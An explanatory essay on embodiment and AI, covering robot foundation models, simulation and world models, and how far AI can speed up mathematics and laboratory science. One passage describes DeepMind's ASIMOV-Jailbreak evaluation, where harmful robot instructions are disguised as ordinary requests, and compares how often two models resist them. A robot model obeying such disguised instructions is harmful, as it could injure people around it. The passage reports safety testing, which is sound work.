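Many VLAs have no sense of touch. They receive pictures and joint positions, so they can detect force only indirectly, for example when a finger stops short of its commanded position. A person steering a robot may also feel little or nothing through the controls. Robot data of this kind therefore leaves out much of what a cook can feel when handling dough. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) lists touch and the control of contact forces among the problems that still need a lot of engineering.

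### A gap of 100,000 years

In *Science Robotics* in August 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He called the shortfall in robot data compared with this text the "100,000-year data gap".

We can roughly reproduce the figure. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, reading them would take about 780 million hours, or 89,000 years without sleep. For comparison, these are the data that 易 reports for GR00T 2, which NVIDIA announced on 9 November 2026:

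| Training data | Hours | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Video filmed from people's own point of view | about 403,000 | The robot's body and its commands |
| People working with hand-held grippers | 10,000 | The robot's arm, with its weight and limited reach |
| People steering robots | 23,500 | Most of what a hand would feel |

The 23,500 hours of teleoperation amount to less than three years, about 33,000 times less than the 780 million hours for the text. Collecting that many hours would take 10,000 people 39 years if each steered a robot for eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

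But an hour of reading can't be compared directly with an hour of moving a robot. Yann LeCun counts bytes instead. He estimates that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes in about 16,000 waking hours, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. By this measure, a few years of experience provides plenty of data. Bytes are a poor measure too, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and children born blind also learn a great deal about the physical world.

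The estimate also compares robot data with the amount of text that developers used, which may be far more than a robot needs. A VLA starts with much of what the vision-language model learned. And robots that are good enough to sell can collect data while they work, without anyone steering them. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots that good, and points to Waymo's self-driving cars as an example. So the gap is real, but we can't infer much from it about how long robots will take to become competent.

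### What developers got for their data

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's first model to control an entire humanoid, including its legs. A smaller version that runs on the robot can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

Gemini Robotics 2's success depended heavily on the task. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%. Screwing a bulb in requires lining it up straight with the socket, while a bulb being unscrewed is already guided by the thread. The humanoid sealed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts. A pair of arms with simple two-fingered grippers had an 89.6%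 success rate on precise insertion tasks, so a more human-like hand was not an advantage for the model.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and measuring out liquids with a pipette. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The 100% is presumably a relative increase, because a rise of 100 percentage points would mean going from never succeeding to always succeeding. A doubling could take a task from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, so the increase alone doesn't show how often the robots succeed.

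DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order needed on the line. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%. 凤凰网科技 notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts this covered, how long they took, or whether the robot kept pace with the line.

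If 96% is the rate for a single bracket and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten correctly only about two times in three. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that performance had improved considerably after a few more weeks of training and dropped only slightly on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). That small drop may be the most useful result, since robots often do worse outside the laboratory.

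#### Folding with unfamiliar arms

The robot-data results discussed so far don't separate learning a task from learning to use a body, but Physical Intelligence came closer with π0.7. The company had recorded people folding T-shirts with a small two-armed robot. It then asked the model to fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are heavy, much larger industrial arms with imprecise grippers. The model had trained on some data from these arms, but none of it showed folding laundry. Because the two robots differed in size and position, the small robot's movements would not have worked on the large one.

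The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold laundry with UR5e arms. Physical Intelligence gave the same task to the people who had made the original recordings, who averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots but had never folded laundry with these arms. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, according to OpenMOSS, though they got further than the model in the attempts that failed. On this one task, π0.7 therefore nearly matched people operating the same robot, as the strict test requires, but its training on robot data disqualifies it from that test.

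The result supports the claim that physical experience is valuable, but weakens the claim that a system must gain it with its own body. Skills recorded on one robot were useful on a heavier robot that moved differently. Google DeepMind (2025) had already reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer movements between robots without further training for each one.

Part of the explanation may be that π0.7 learned from records of very uneven quality. Physical Intelligence found that simply combining data from robots, people and the models' own attempts gave poor results. It had to label each recording with details such as how fast and how well the robot had worked. The model could then learn to recognise clumsy work from the clumsy attempts, and could be told to work quickly and carefully when in use.

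#### Five demonstrations

NVIDIA tested how many demonstrations GR00T 2 needed to learn a task, using 50 tasks that the robot had never done. 易 reports that the model succeeded in 40% of attempts with no demonstration, 71% after further training on one demonstration per task, and 95% after five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, and the training took about 30 minutes on a single graphics card.

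This would be very encouraging to someone who wants a robot to do a new job, but the three minutes of data come on top of more than 400,000 hours of other data. 易 also cautions that these are NVIDIA's own experiments and are still some way from long, reliable operation in a factory.

GR00T 2 also worked better when a general-purpose reasoning model directed it, planning the job, checking progress and dealing with dropped parts. When repeatedly assembling three kinds of toy, it completed 71% to 84% of attempts alone and 97% or 98% with the reasoning model. So physical training seems to have left GR00T 2 weak at noticing and correcting mistakes, which a model with less physical experience could help with. Robot training is still hard to replace where speed matters. A light version of GR00T 2 predicts its next movements in about 124 milliseconds on a humanoid's own computer, while GPT-6 Astra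 averaged 18.56 seconds per decision on a different benchmark.

### Does robot training improve anything else?

These results would matter little for work that involves no movement, such as theory, programming or law. The strongest claim for embodiment is that physical experience makes a system better at thinking in general, so that models in datacentres would fall behind even at this work. A good test would be to train two copies of the same model with the same amount of computing, giving one robot data and the other extra text, pictures and video, and then compare them on problems unrelated to robots.

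PaLM-E, the 2023 Google model from which the company made RT-2, showed that general data can help with robot tasks, though people often cite it as evidence that robot data helps with other tasks. Danny Driess and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of text, captioned pictures and robot tasks did much better on robot tasks than models trained only on those tasks, an effect they called positive transfer. The largest version also set a record on a test of questions about pictures that require outside knowledge, but robot tasks made up less than a tenth of its training mixture, so they are unlikely to be the main reason.

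In the same study, the training also made the models worse at generating text. The smallest PaLM-E, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87% of its performance on text-generation tests relative to the language model it was built from. The largest, with 562 billion, lost only 4%. The training included ordinary pictures as well as robot data, so we can't attribute the whole loss to the robot data, but the result suggests that a large model can learn from a new kind of data while keeping most of its language ability.

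Later studies found that robot training alone can do similar damage. In 2025, Zhongyi Zhou and colleagues reported in *ChatVLA* that training on robot movements can overwrite a model's ability to connect pictures with words, leaving some VLAs very poor at answering questions about what they see. Zhou's team recovered much of the ability by adding ordinary pictures and text back into the training. Driess, by then at Physical Intelligence, traced part of the problem to the action decoder. The decoder starts with random weights, and the corrections it sends back early in training disrupt the vision-language model. When his team blocked those corrections, the VLA learned faster and followed instructions better.

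These studies show that developers can avoid most of the harm. They don't show that robot experience brings a general benefit.

Training on robot experience would most plausibly improve a model's spatial reasoning. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model, which is built to reason about physical scenes, was 91.3% accurate at identifying when a key event happened in a video, competing with much larger models at a fraction of the cost. This ability is also useful outside robotics, such as for editing sports footage. But a developer could teach it with labelled videos, so we can't tell from the score whether any of it came from moving a robot.

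One comparison favours general training. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak test presents harmful instructions for robots disguised as normal requests. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of them, against 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The models differ in many ways besides robot training, so this is weak evidence about the effect of that training, but it does show that a specialised model can do worse even on questions about robots.

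The evidence for a general benefit is therefore thin, and no laboratory seems to have published the two-copy experiment for a leading model. We may learn more soon, because OpenAI has reportedly moved its robotics researchers into the team that builds its main models. If robot data did make models better at mathematics or law, that team would have good reason to collect more of it.

### Why a glass falls on the real robot

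A datacentre might be able to replace physical robot experience with simulation. In a physics simulator, thousands of robots can practise at once, faster than real time, without breaking anything. However, performance drops when a skill learned in simulation is used on a physical robot, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. One cause is the difference between simulated and real friction.

Suppose a gripper holds a glass between two fingers, each pressing with a force F. The friction coefficient, μ, measures how well the finger grips the glass. Friction can support a weight of at most 2 × μ × F, so the robot keeps hold of the glass if

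2 × μ × F ≥ weight

A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the simulator's programmer sets the friction coefficient, μ, to 0.5, two fingers pressing with 2.9 newtons each can just hold it. The model learns to press with 3.5 newtons per finger, which leaves some margin without risking a breakage, and it never drops a glass in the simulator. In a real kitchen the glass is wet, and μ is 0.2. Friction can support only 2 × 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.4 newtons, less than half the weight, so the glass falls every time. More practice in the same simulator would only make the model apply the wrong force more consistently.

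Engineers can instead use domain randomisation, varying the friction from one attempt to the next, say between 0.2 and 0.8. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes how researchers use it to vary both the appearance and the behaviour of a simulated world. A model that can't estimate how slippery a glass is would have to press with 7.4 newtons every time, which is safe for the glass but might crush a paper cup. A model with a memory of the last few moments can test the friction by gripping gently, starting to lift, and pressing harder if the glass slips. Because this strategy doesn't depend on one particular friction value, it can work in a kitchen the simulator never reproduced.

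In 2019, OpenAI showed that simulation alone can produce a difficult physical skill, although the result was far from reliable. Its robot hand turned the faces of a Rubik's cube using a controller trained only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, while the software varied properties such as friction and cube size over ever wider ranges. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The real hand finished 60% of cubes that needed a moderate number of turns and 20% of the most thoroughly scrambled ones.

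Randomisation helps only if the real world lies within the range of simulated ones. The formula above ignores that a soft fingertip spreads as it presses, and that water between it and the glass behaves differently as the finger slides. Varying μ can't correct for these omissions. Cloth is even harder to simulate, because a shirt can bend and touch itself almost anywhere, and a small error in one fold changes the shape that the next fold starts from.

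Robots have learned to walk in simulation for years, partly because a foot on hard ground is relatively simple to model. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that researchers now use simulation to teach finer work, such as aligning gears and connecting cables. NVIDIA, which published the article, sells the chips that run these simulations, but the shift to finer work is plausible because gears and connectors are mostly rigid. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cautions that good scores in a simulator have not shown that robots will be dependable outside it.

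Simulation doesn't entirely remove the need for bodies, because somebody still has to measure how slippery wet glass is, or at least check that the range of friction values in the simulation includes the real one. But one laboratory can do this for everyone, and it takes far less physical work than practising every skill on a robot.

### Learning the simulator from video

Developers can also train a network to predict what will happen, instead of writing the equations. Such a world model could in principle learn from videos how a shirt falls.

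Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a person or an agent move around in it. It runs at 24 frames a second, and the world stays consistent for a few minutes. It is useful for practising navigation, but the range of actions is limited, and a scene can look right while getting physical properties wrong, such as how slippery a glass is.

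Internet video also lacks the commands a robot would need to produce the events it shows. Meta addressed this problem with V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025. It first trained the model on more than a million hours of video to predict missing parts of a scene, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, including the arms' movements, so that the model could learn the effects of a robot's actions. To pick up an object, the model predicted the results of many possible movements and chose the one whose result looked most like a picture of the goal. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it moved unfamiliar objects with success rates of 65% to 80%, but it took about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

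NVIDIA's DreamZero, from early 2026, predicts future video and the robot's movements together. In NVIDIA's tests on real robots, it generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as the best VLAs, and it adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of data. GR00T 2 uses the same general design. Because it predicts images as well as movements, it can learn from videos of people working, even though they contain no robot commands.

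易 reports that as NVIDIA added more video of people to GR00T 2's training, the model's average progress on 72 real tasks rose from 50% to 70%. A robot also used video of people to learn to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper. It succeeded in 65% of attempts without any teleoperated examples of that task, though it still needed general data on how its own body moved.

World models can also produce training data. The Robot Report describes DreamGen, an NVIDIA system that generates videos of robots doing tasks, to replace some of the demonstrations people would otherwise have to record. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* lists these videos in the model's training data, alongside real and simulated robot data.

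### The argument over surrogate data

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that simulation, video of people and hand-held grippers cannot replace real robot data. He calls these sources surrogate data and compares them to a spork, which is meant to work as both a spoon and a fork but does neither job well.

Levine argues that surrogate data, such as video of human hands, helps with fewer behaviours as models improve. Training on it helps only with behaviour that works on the real robot, that the surrogate can show, and that the model treats as the same in both settings. A weak model may not distinguish a human hand from a gripper, so it applies what it saw the hand do. A stronger model distinguishes them and learns that hands do one thing and grippers another. Engineers can hide the difference, for example by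 editing the hands out of the video, but this withholds information the model could have used. Levine accepts surrogate data as a supplement to real experience, in the way that a good tennis player can learn from watching a champion.

One reader replied under the essay that its conclusion was close to a tautology, since the best training for a task is obviously the task itself. This reader thought it more useful to ask how much practice on the real task a robot needs, because tennis players build most of their skill through drills. Another suggested that simulators might improve faster than models learn to tell them from reality, and proposed measuring whether a vision-language-action model gets worse as the share of synthetic data in its training rises. Levine reported that about half of those who had told him the essay was obvious meant it was obviously right, while the rest meant it was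 obviously wrong.

The reader who asked about quantity has the better of the argument, I think the evidence suggests, at least for forecasting.

A 2025 study from Levine's company found that VLAs benefited more from video of people, with the hands left undisguised, once they had trained on a wide enough variety of robot data. Stronger models made better use of the surrogate, the opposite of what the shrinking overlap would predict. But they became stronger by training on data from real robots, so the study also supports his view of surrogates as a supplement. π0.7 learns from video of people too, and uses a small world model to generate images of what each step should look like when finished.

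LeCun, who has left Meta to found a company that builds world models, puts much more weight on observation. He argues that children learn most of how the world works by watching it, and that text contains too little information to replace this. He also thinks that predicting every pixel wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. V-JEPA 2 follows his proposal to predict a more abstract summary of the scene. The best evidence for his position is that, after the model had been trained only on observation, 62 hours of robot data were enough for it to control a robot, though slowly and on simple tasks.

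Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose company World Labs also builds world models, argued in a November 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*, that AI needs spatial intelligence, the ability to understand, imagine and interact with three-dimensional worlds. She calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". She thinks world models could ease the shortage of robot data by generating many varied simulated environments for robots to practise in.

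LeCun and Li both argue more against relying on text than for giving AI a body. A world model trained on video can run in a datacentre, along with the simulated robots that practise inside it. The success of general-purpose models at controlling robots is evidence against their view, but weaker evidence than it first appears, because those models also train on pictures and video. Neither proposal solves the problem of touch, since a video of someone holding a wet glass doesn't record how hard they are gripping it.

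GR00T 2 could provide a more direct test of Levine's claim. NVIDIA varied the amount of human video and measured the gain. Someone could instead keep the amount of video fixed, gradually reduce the 23,500 hours of teleoperation, and see at what point five demonstrations stop being enough.

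## How much science can AI agents do without physical experiments?

Amodei's country of geniuses would do more research than household tasks such as picking up a glass, and research depends on physical experience in a different way. Proving a theorem requires no experiments, but finding out whether a drug works requires giving it to patients. Most science lies somewhere between, so how much AI agents could do without experiments depends largely on how far better thinking can make up for slow or scarce data.

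### The marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei asks how much research gains from adding more intelligence, which economists would call the marginal return to intelligence. Marginal returns can be low when something else is in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five things that can hold research back when intelligence is plentiful.

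Cells in a dish can take days to multiply, and an experiment on mice can take months. When each experiment builds on the last, these waits add up, so a large project may have a minimum length that more intelligence can't reduce.

A laboratory may also lack data. Amodei once worked on measuring the proteins in biological samples, and he recalls that the results left out a lot, such as which part of a cell a protein came from. A more intelligent analyst couldn't have recovered that information, because the instrument hadn't recorded it.

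Some systems are too complex to predict even with good data. If a physicist releases a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) twice from nearly the same position, the two swings soon look nothing alike, and a far better computer could forecast only a little further ahead. People also impose constraints. A laboratory needs regulators' permission and willing volunteers before it can test a promising drug on anyone.

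The last limit is physical law. For example, a conventional light microscope can't distinguish details much closer together than half a wavelength of light, however good its lenses are.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in time, but not around physical law. Even when a physical law rules out one method, people can sometimes get the result they wanted with another. Since 2006, for example, researchers have made images much sharper than the half-wavelength limit by making fluorescent molecules light up at different times and locating them one by one.

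From this he forecasts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, enough to eliminate most cancer and prevent nearly all natural infectious disease. His main reason is that more than half of the progress in biology arguably comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

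The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because biologists spent part of the 25 years finding out what the unusual DNA sequences did, which nobody could have deduced from the sequences alone. They noticed the sequences in 1987, but no experiment confirmed that bacteria use them against viruses until 2007.

Clinical trials often take years, which is an objection to the forecast. Amodei replies that they are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a large trial to detect such a small benefit. As a rule of thumb, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. The first mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Amodei thinks a delay of about a year per drug would be compatible with his forecast, as long as many drugs go through trials at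 once. But he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to go right the first time.

### Faster thinking and slow experiments

Amodei's tenfold speed-up is a guess, but a formula from computing helps to show what it would require. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job saves, at most, the time that part takes. Suppose that p is the share of research time that goes on thinking, and that thinking becomes s times faster. Then:

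speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a one-year project is half thinking and half experiments, an AI that thinks 100 times faster than human researchers would cut the six months of thinking to about two days. The experiments would still take six months, so the project would finish only about twice as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
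|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the smartest people for 5 to 10 years, when it could become much smarter. If being smarter only meant thinking faster, the extra intelligence would hardly matter outside fields that are nearly all thinking. For example, a laboratory that splits its time equally between thinking and experiments could at most double its speed.

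To get a tenfold speed-up from faster thinking alone, with s = 100, thinking would have to take up about 91% of the time. That is hard to believe of biology, given Amodei's own description of it. His forecast therefore depends on AI also reducing the time that experiments take. If AI cuts that time by a factor of k, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/k + p/s)

If physical experiments take half of a project's time and AI does the other half 100 times faster, a tenfold overall speed-up requires cutting the time spent on experiments by a factor of about 5.3. A smarter AI could help a great deal with this, because the size of the cut depends on how well it plans.

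Suppose that one of 64 ingredients is ruining a reaction, and each test takes a day. Testing them one at a time could take 63 days. Testing 32 together, then 16 from whichever half contains the harmful ingredient, and so on, takes six days. A laboratory with enough equipment could test all 64 separately on the same day. But if a particular combination of ingredients is ruining the reaction, there are 2,016 possible pairs and 41,664 possible trios, so the researcher also needs a good theory to decide which ones to test.

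Simulation can replace some experiments altogether. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, often in minutes, while finding the shape in a laboratory could take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over five decades and put in a public database. Most questions in biology, such as how a given patient will respond to a new drug, have no comparable record for a model to learn from.

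The formula can also overestimate how much time AI saves. It assumes that faster thinking shortens the project, but a laboratory may already have more ideas than it can test. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI can propose new materials far faster than traditional laboratories can evaluate them. In that case, more proposals help only if they are better than those already waiting to be tested.

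### Mathematics without a laboratory

In pure mathematics p is close to 1, so faster thinking can bring almost its full benefit. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used an internal version to get new results on ten major open problems. The computing needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000 in total, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

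In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372, the model fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

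The October results also included one in theoretical computer science, a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast algorithm takes about n × log n steps for n data points. The new one takes about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, a saving far too small to notice on any real computer. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some uses.

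On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge guided Claude for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), so the work was less automatic than the October results. Still, neither he nor Claude needed a laboratory. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems.

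### What a proof checker provides

The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. Written versions came to more than 250,000 pages, which would have taken people a very long time to check. Lean's users checked the proof by computer in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met: experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, Alpöge's code compiled, it proved exactly that statement, and several checking programs accepted the proof.

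Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled, the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. He published his scripts so anyone could repeat the work.

An AI can use a proof-checking program while it looks for a proof, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did. The AI gets an exact answer that is the same on every run, and it can find out which step failed. Copying the program costs almost nothing, so a million agents can each have their own copy.

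Laboratories repeat measurements because the results vary, and include samples with known answers, called controls, to detect faulty equipment. They need time, materials and a separate set of instruments for each experiment they run in parallel. An experiment may fail because the hypothesis is wrong or because someone used a stale chemical.

The mathematicians still had to check that the formal statement meant what they thought it meant. Experimenters must likewise check that an instrument measures what they care about, in addition to dealing with the other difficulties of physical experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) draws a similar contrast. It attributes rapid progress in mathematics and physics to ideas that people can often evaluate without touching the physical world, whereas progress in biology "runs through the lab".

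### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Georgescu and Narayanamurti give a different explanation for AI's success in mathematics. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, they argue that science depends on tacit knowledge, and that mathematics seems to be an exception because it is among the most formalised and best-documented disciplines.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made tacit knowledge a subject of study in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by steering towards the side on which the bicycle starts to fall, but few cyclists could state this rule, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner much. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among physicists trying to build a new kind of laser. The laboratories in his study that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built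 one, and none had relied on written instructions alone.

Georgescu and Narayanamurti compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg. Published work is the tip, and only part of it is available for training AI. About 35% of the publications in one large database are free to read, and publishers' deals with AI companies bring the share available for training to a little under half. Laboratory notebooks and technical manuals lie just below the surface. Deeper still is what researchers and technicians know but have never recorded, including nearly all their failed attempts. A model trained on the literature would therefore have data on what worked, but much less on why it worked or what else people had tried first. Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose training one model on successes alone and another on both successes and failures, then comparing them on the same test.

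Georgescu and Narayanamurti's argument covers two kinds of knowledge, the results of failed experiments and bodily skill, which call for different remedies. Failed experiments go unrecorded mostly because nobody has a reason to publish them, so a company that keeps good records can collect the results without a robot. Periodic Labs, which launched with $300 million, plans to collect them in its own automated laboratories. One of its founders, Liam Fedus, calls intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" for new knowledge, according to Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*. Bodily skill is harder to record, and Georgescu and Narayanamurti think robots will ultimately have to learn it by practising in the laboratory, much as PhD students do.

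Software is a useful test of their explanation. Programmers also rely on a great deal of unwritten knowledge about why a system works as it does, yet AI agents have become very good at programming. They can run the code and see what happens. This suggests that quick, reliable feedback can make up for a lot of missing knowledge, and that experimental science is difficult for AI at least partly because its feedback is slow. (Experiments in AI research itself run on chips, so they are closer to software than to biology here.)

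#### Novices at the bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's advice helps people who lack laboratory skills. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks to attempt biology tasks without human guidance. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models.

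Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

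The benefit was much clearer for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models outperformed novices without them on seven of eight sets of biology questions and exercises, and outperformed experts on three of the four sets with expert results. Models working alone often did better than novices using them.

Tacit knowledge probably explains part of the difference. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as we would expect if watching a procedure conveys more than reading about it. But the models also gave incorrect technical advice, so tacit knowledge isn't the whole explanation. And more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, although experts had expected this to be difficult without a mentor. Some skills that experts call tacit may be easier to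 learn from videos than the experts think. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so their mistakes are a poor guide to current models.

#### The mouse surgeon and the centrifuge

Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) describes a skill that would be much harder to learn from a video. Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student at Harvard, has implanted tiny lenses in the brains of hundreds of mice. She navigates by landmarks on the skull, but these differ between mice, so she adjusts according to what she sees and feels. When she trained an undergraduate, she struggled to explain how she knew where to aim.

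Most laboratory equipment is also designed for people to operate by hand. Nautilus reports that scientists use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 different kinds of instruments, and that manufacturers have automated only a few hundred. An automated centrifuge costs about $80,000, while an ordinary one costs $2,000. Medra, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, is therefore teaching general-purpose robot arms to use the ordinary equipment. Its chief executive, Michelle Lee, wants scientists to train a robot as they would a research assistant, by watching it work and correcting it.

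Lee expects Medra to switch to humanoids in about three years. Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who estimated the 100,000-year data gap, called this "science fiction", because laboratory work needs dexterity that nobody knows how to reproduce. Lee then said that full human dexterity was more likely to take five to ten years. Nathan Lepora, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, thinks a humanoid is unnecessary, since an arm hanging from the ceiling would do if it had a good enough hand.

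They also disagree about whether robots need touch. The roboticist Benjie Holson chose a set of tasks that he thought would need force feedback or many-fingered hands, including spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out. Physical Intelligence completed them in three months with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson concluded that useful manipulation might need only more data, not a new invention. Lepora still doubts that vision will be enough, and he hasn't seen such robots use tools properly. Lepora's doubts seem well founded for an operation like Chahyadinata's, where the surgeon relies partly on feel.

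### Laboratories that a model can run

Many experiments need much less dexterity than surgery. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to try to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture has dozens of possible ingredients, which affect one another, so people have found it difficult to optimise. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how the model worked through six rounds of experiments.

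In each round, GPT-5 designed mixtures for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Software rejected any design that the equipment couldn't carry out. Robots filled the wells, moved the plates, kept them warm (usually for 20 hours) and measured how brightly each mixture glowed. The brightness indicated how much of a fluorescent test protein the mixture had made. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

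The project tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, which another team had published during the project. It also made 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues took the $698 from that team's published figures and did not run the old recipe alongside the new one, so some of the difference could come from differences between the laboratories. The improvement may also be fairly specific to this protein. When they used one of the new mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six were plentiful enough to show up on a standard test.

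GPT-5 wasn't solely responsible for the improvement. The largest gain came in the fourth round, after the staff had given it internet access, data-analysis tools and the rival team's paper. They had also switched to a different DNA template and improved the way they prepared the bacterial extract. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. But before it saw the paper, GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that proved important in the rival team's recipe.

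Early in the project, the laboratory's results were also less consistent than a proof checker's. Results from identical mixtures on the same plate typically varied by more than 40% of the average. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes. People then tested the liquids by hand, found that some ingredients were forming solids or dispensing badly, and changed the solutions. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

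At the University of California, Berkeley, Fei and colleagues built a laboratory inside a sealed box of nitrogen for solid materials that air would spoil. They used three agents based on GPT-5 to search for lithium compounds that might improve batteries. The first looked for odd results and proposed experiments to explain them, and the second looked for patterns and applied them to untried combinations of metals. After 289 samples, a third agent replaced the second and chose from a statistical model's candidates.

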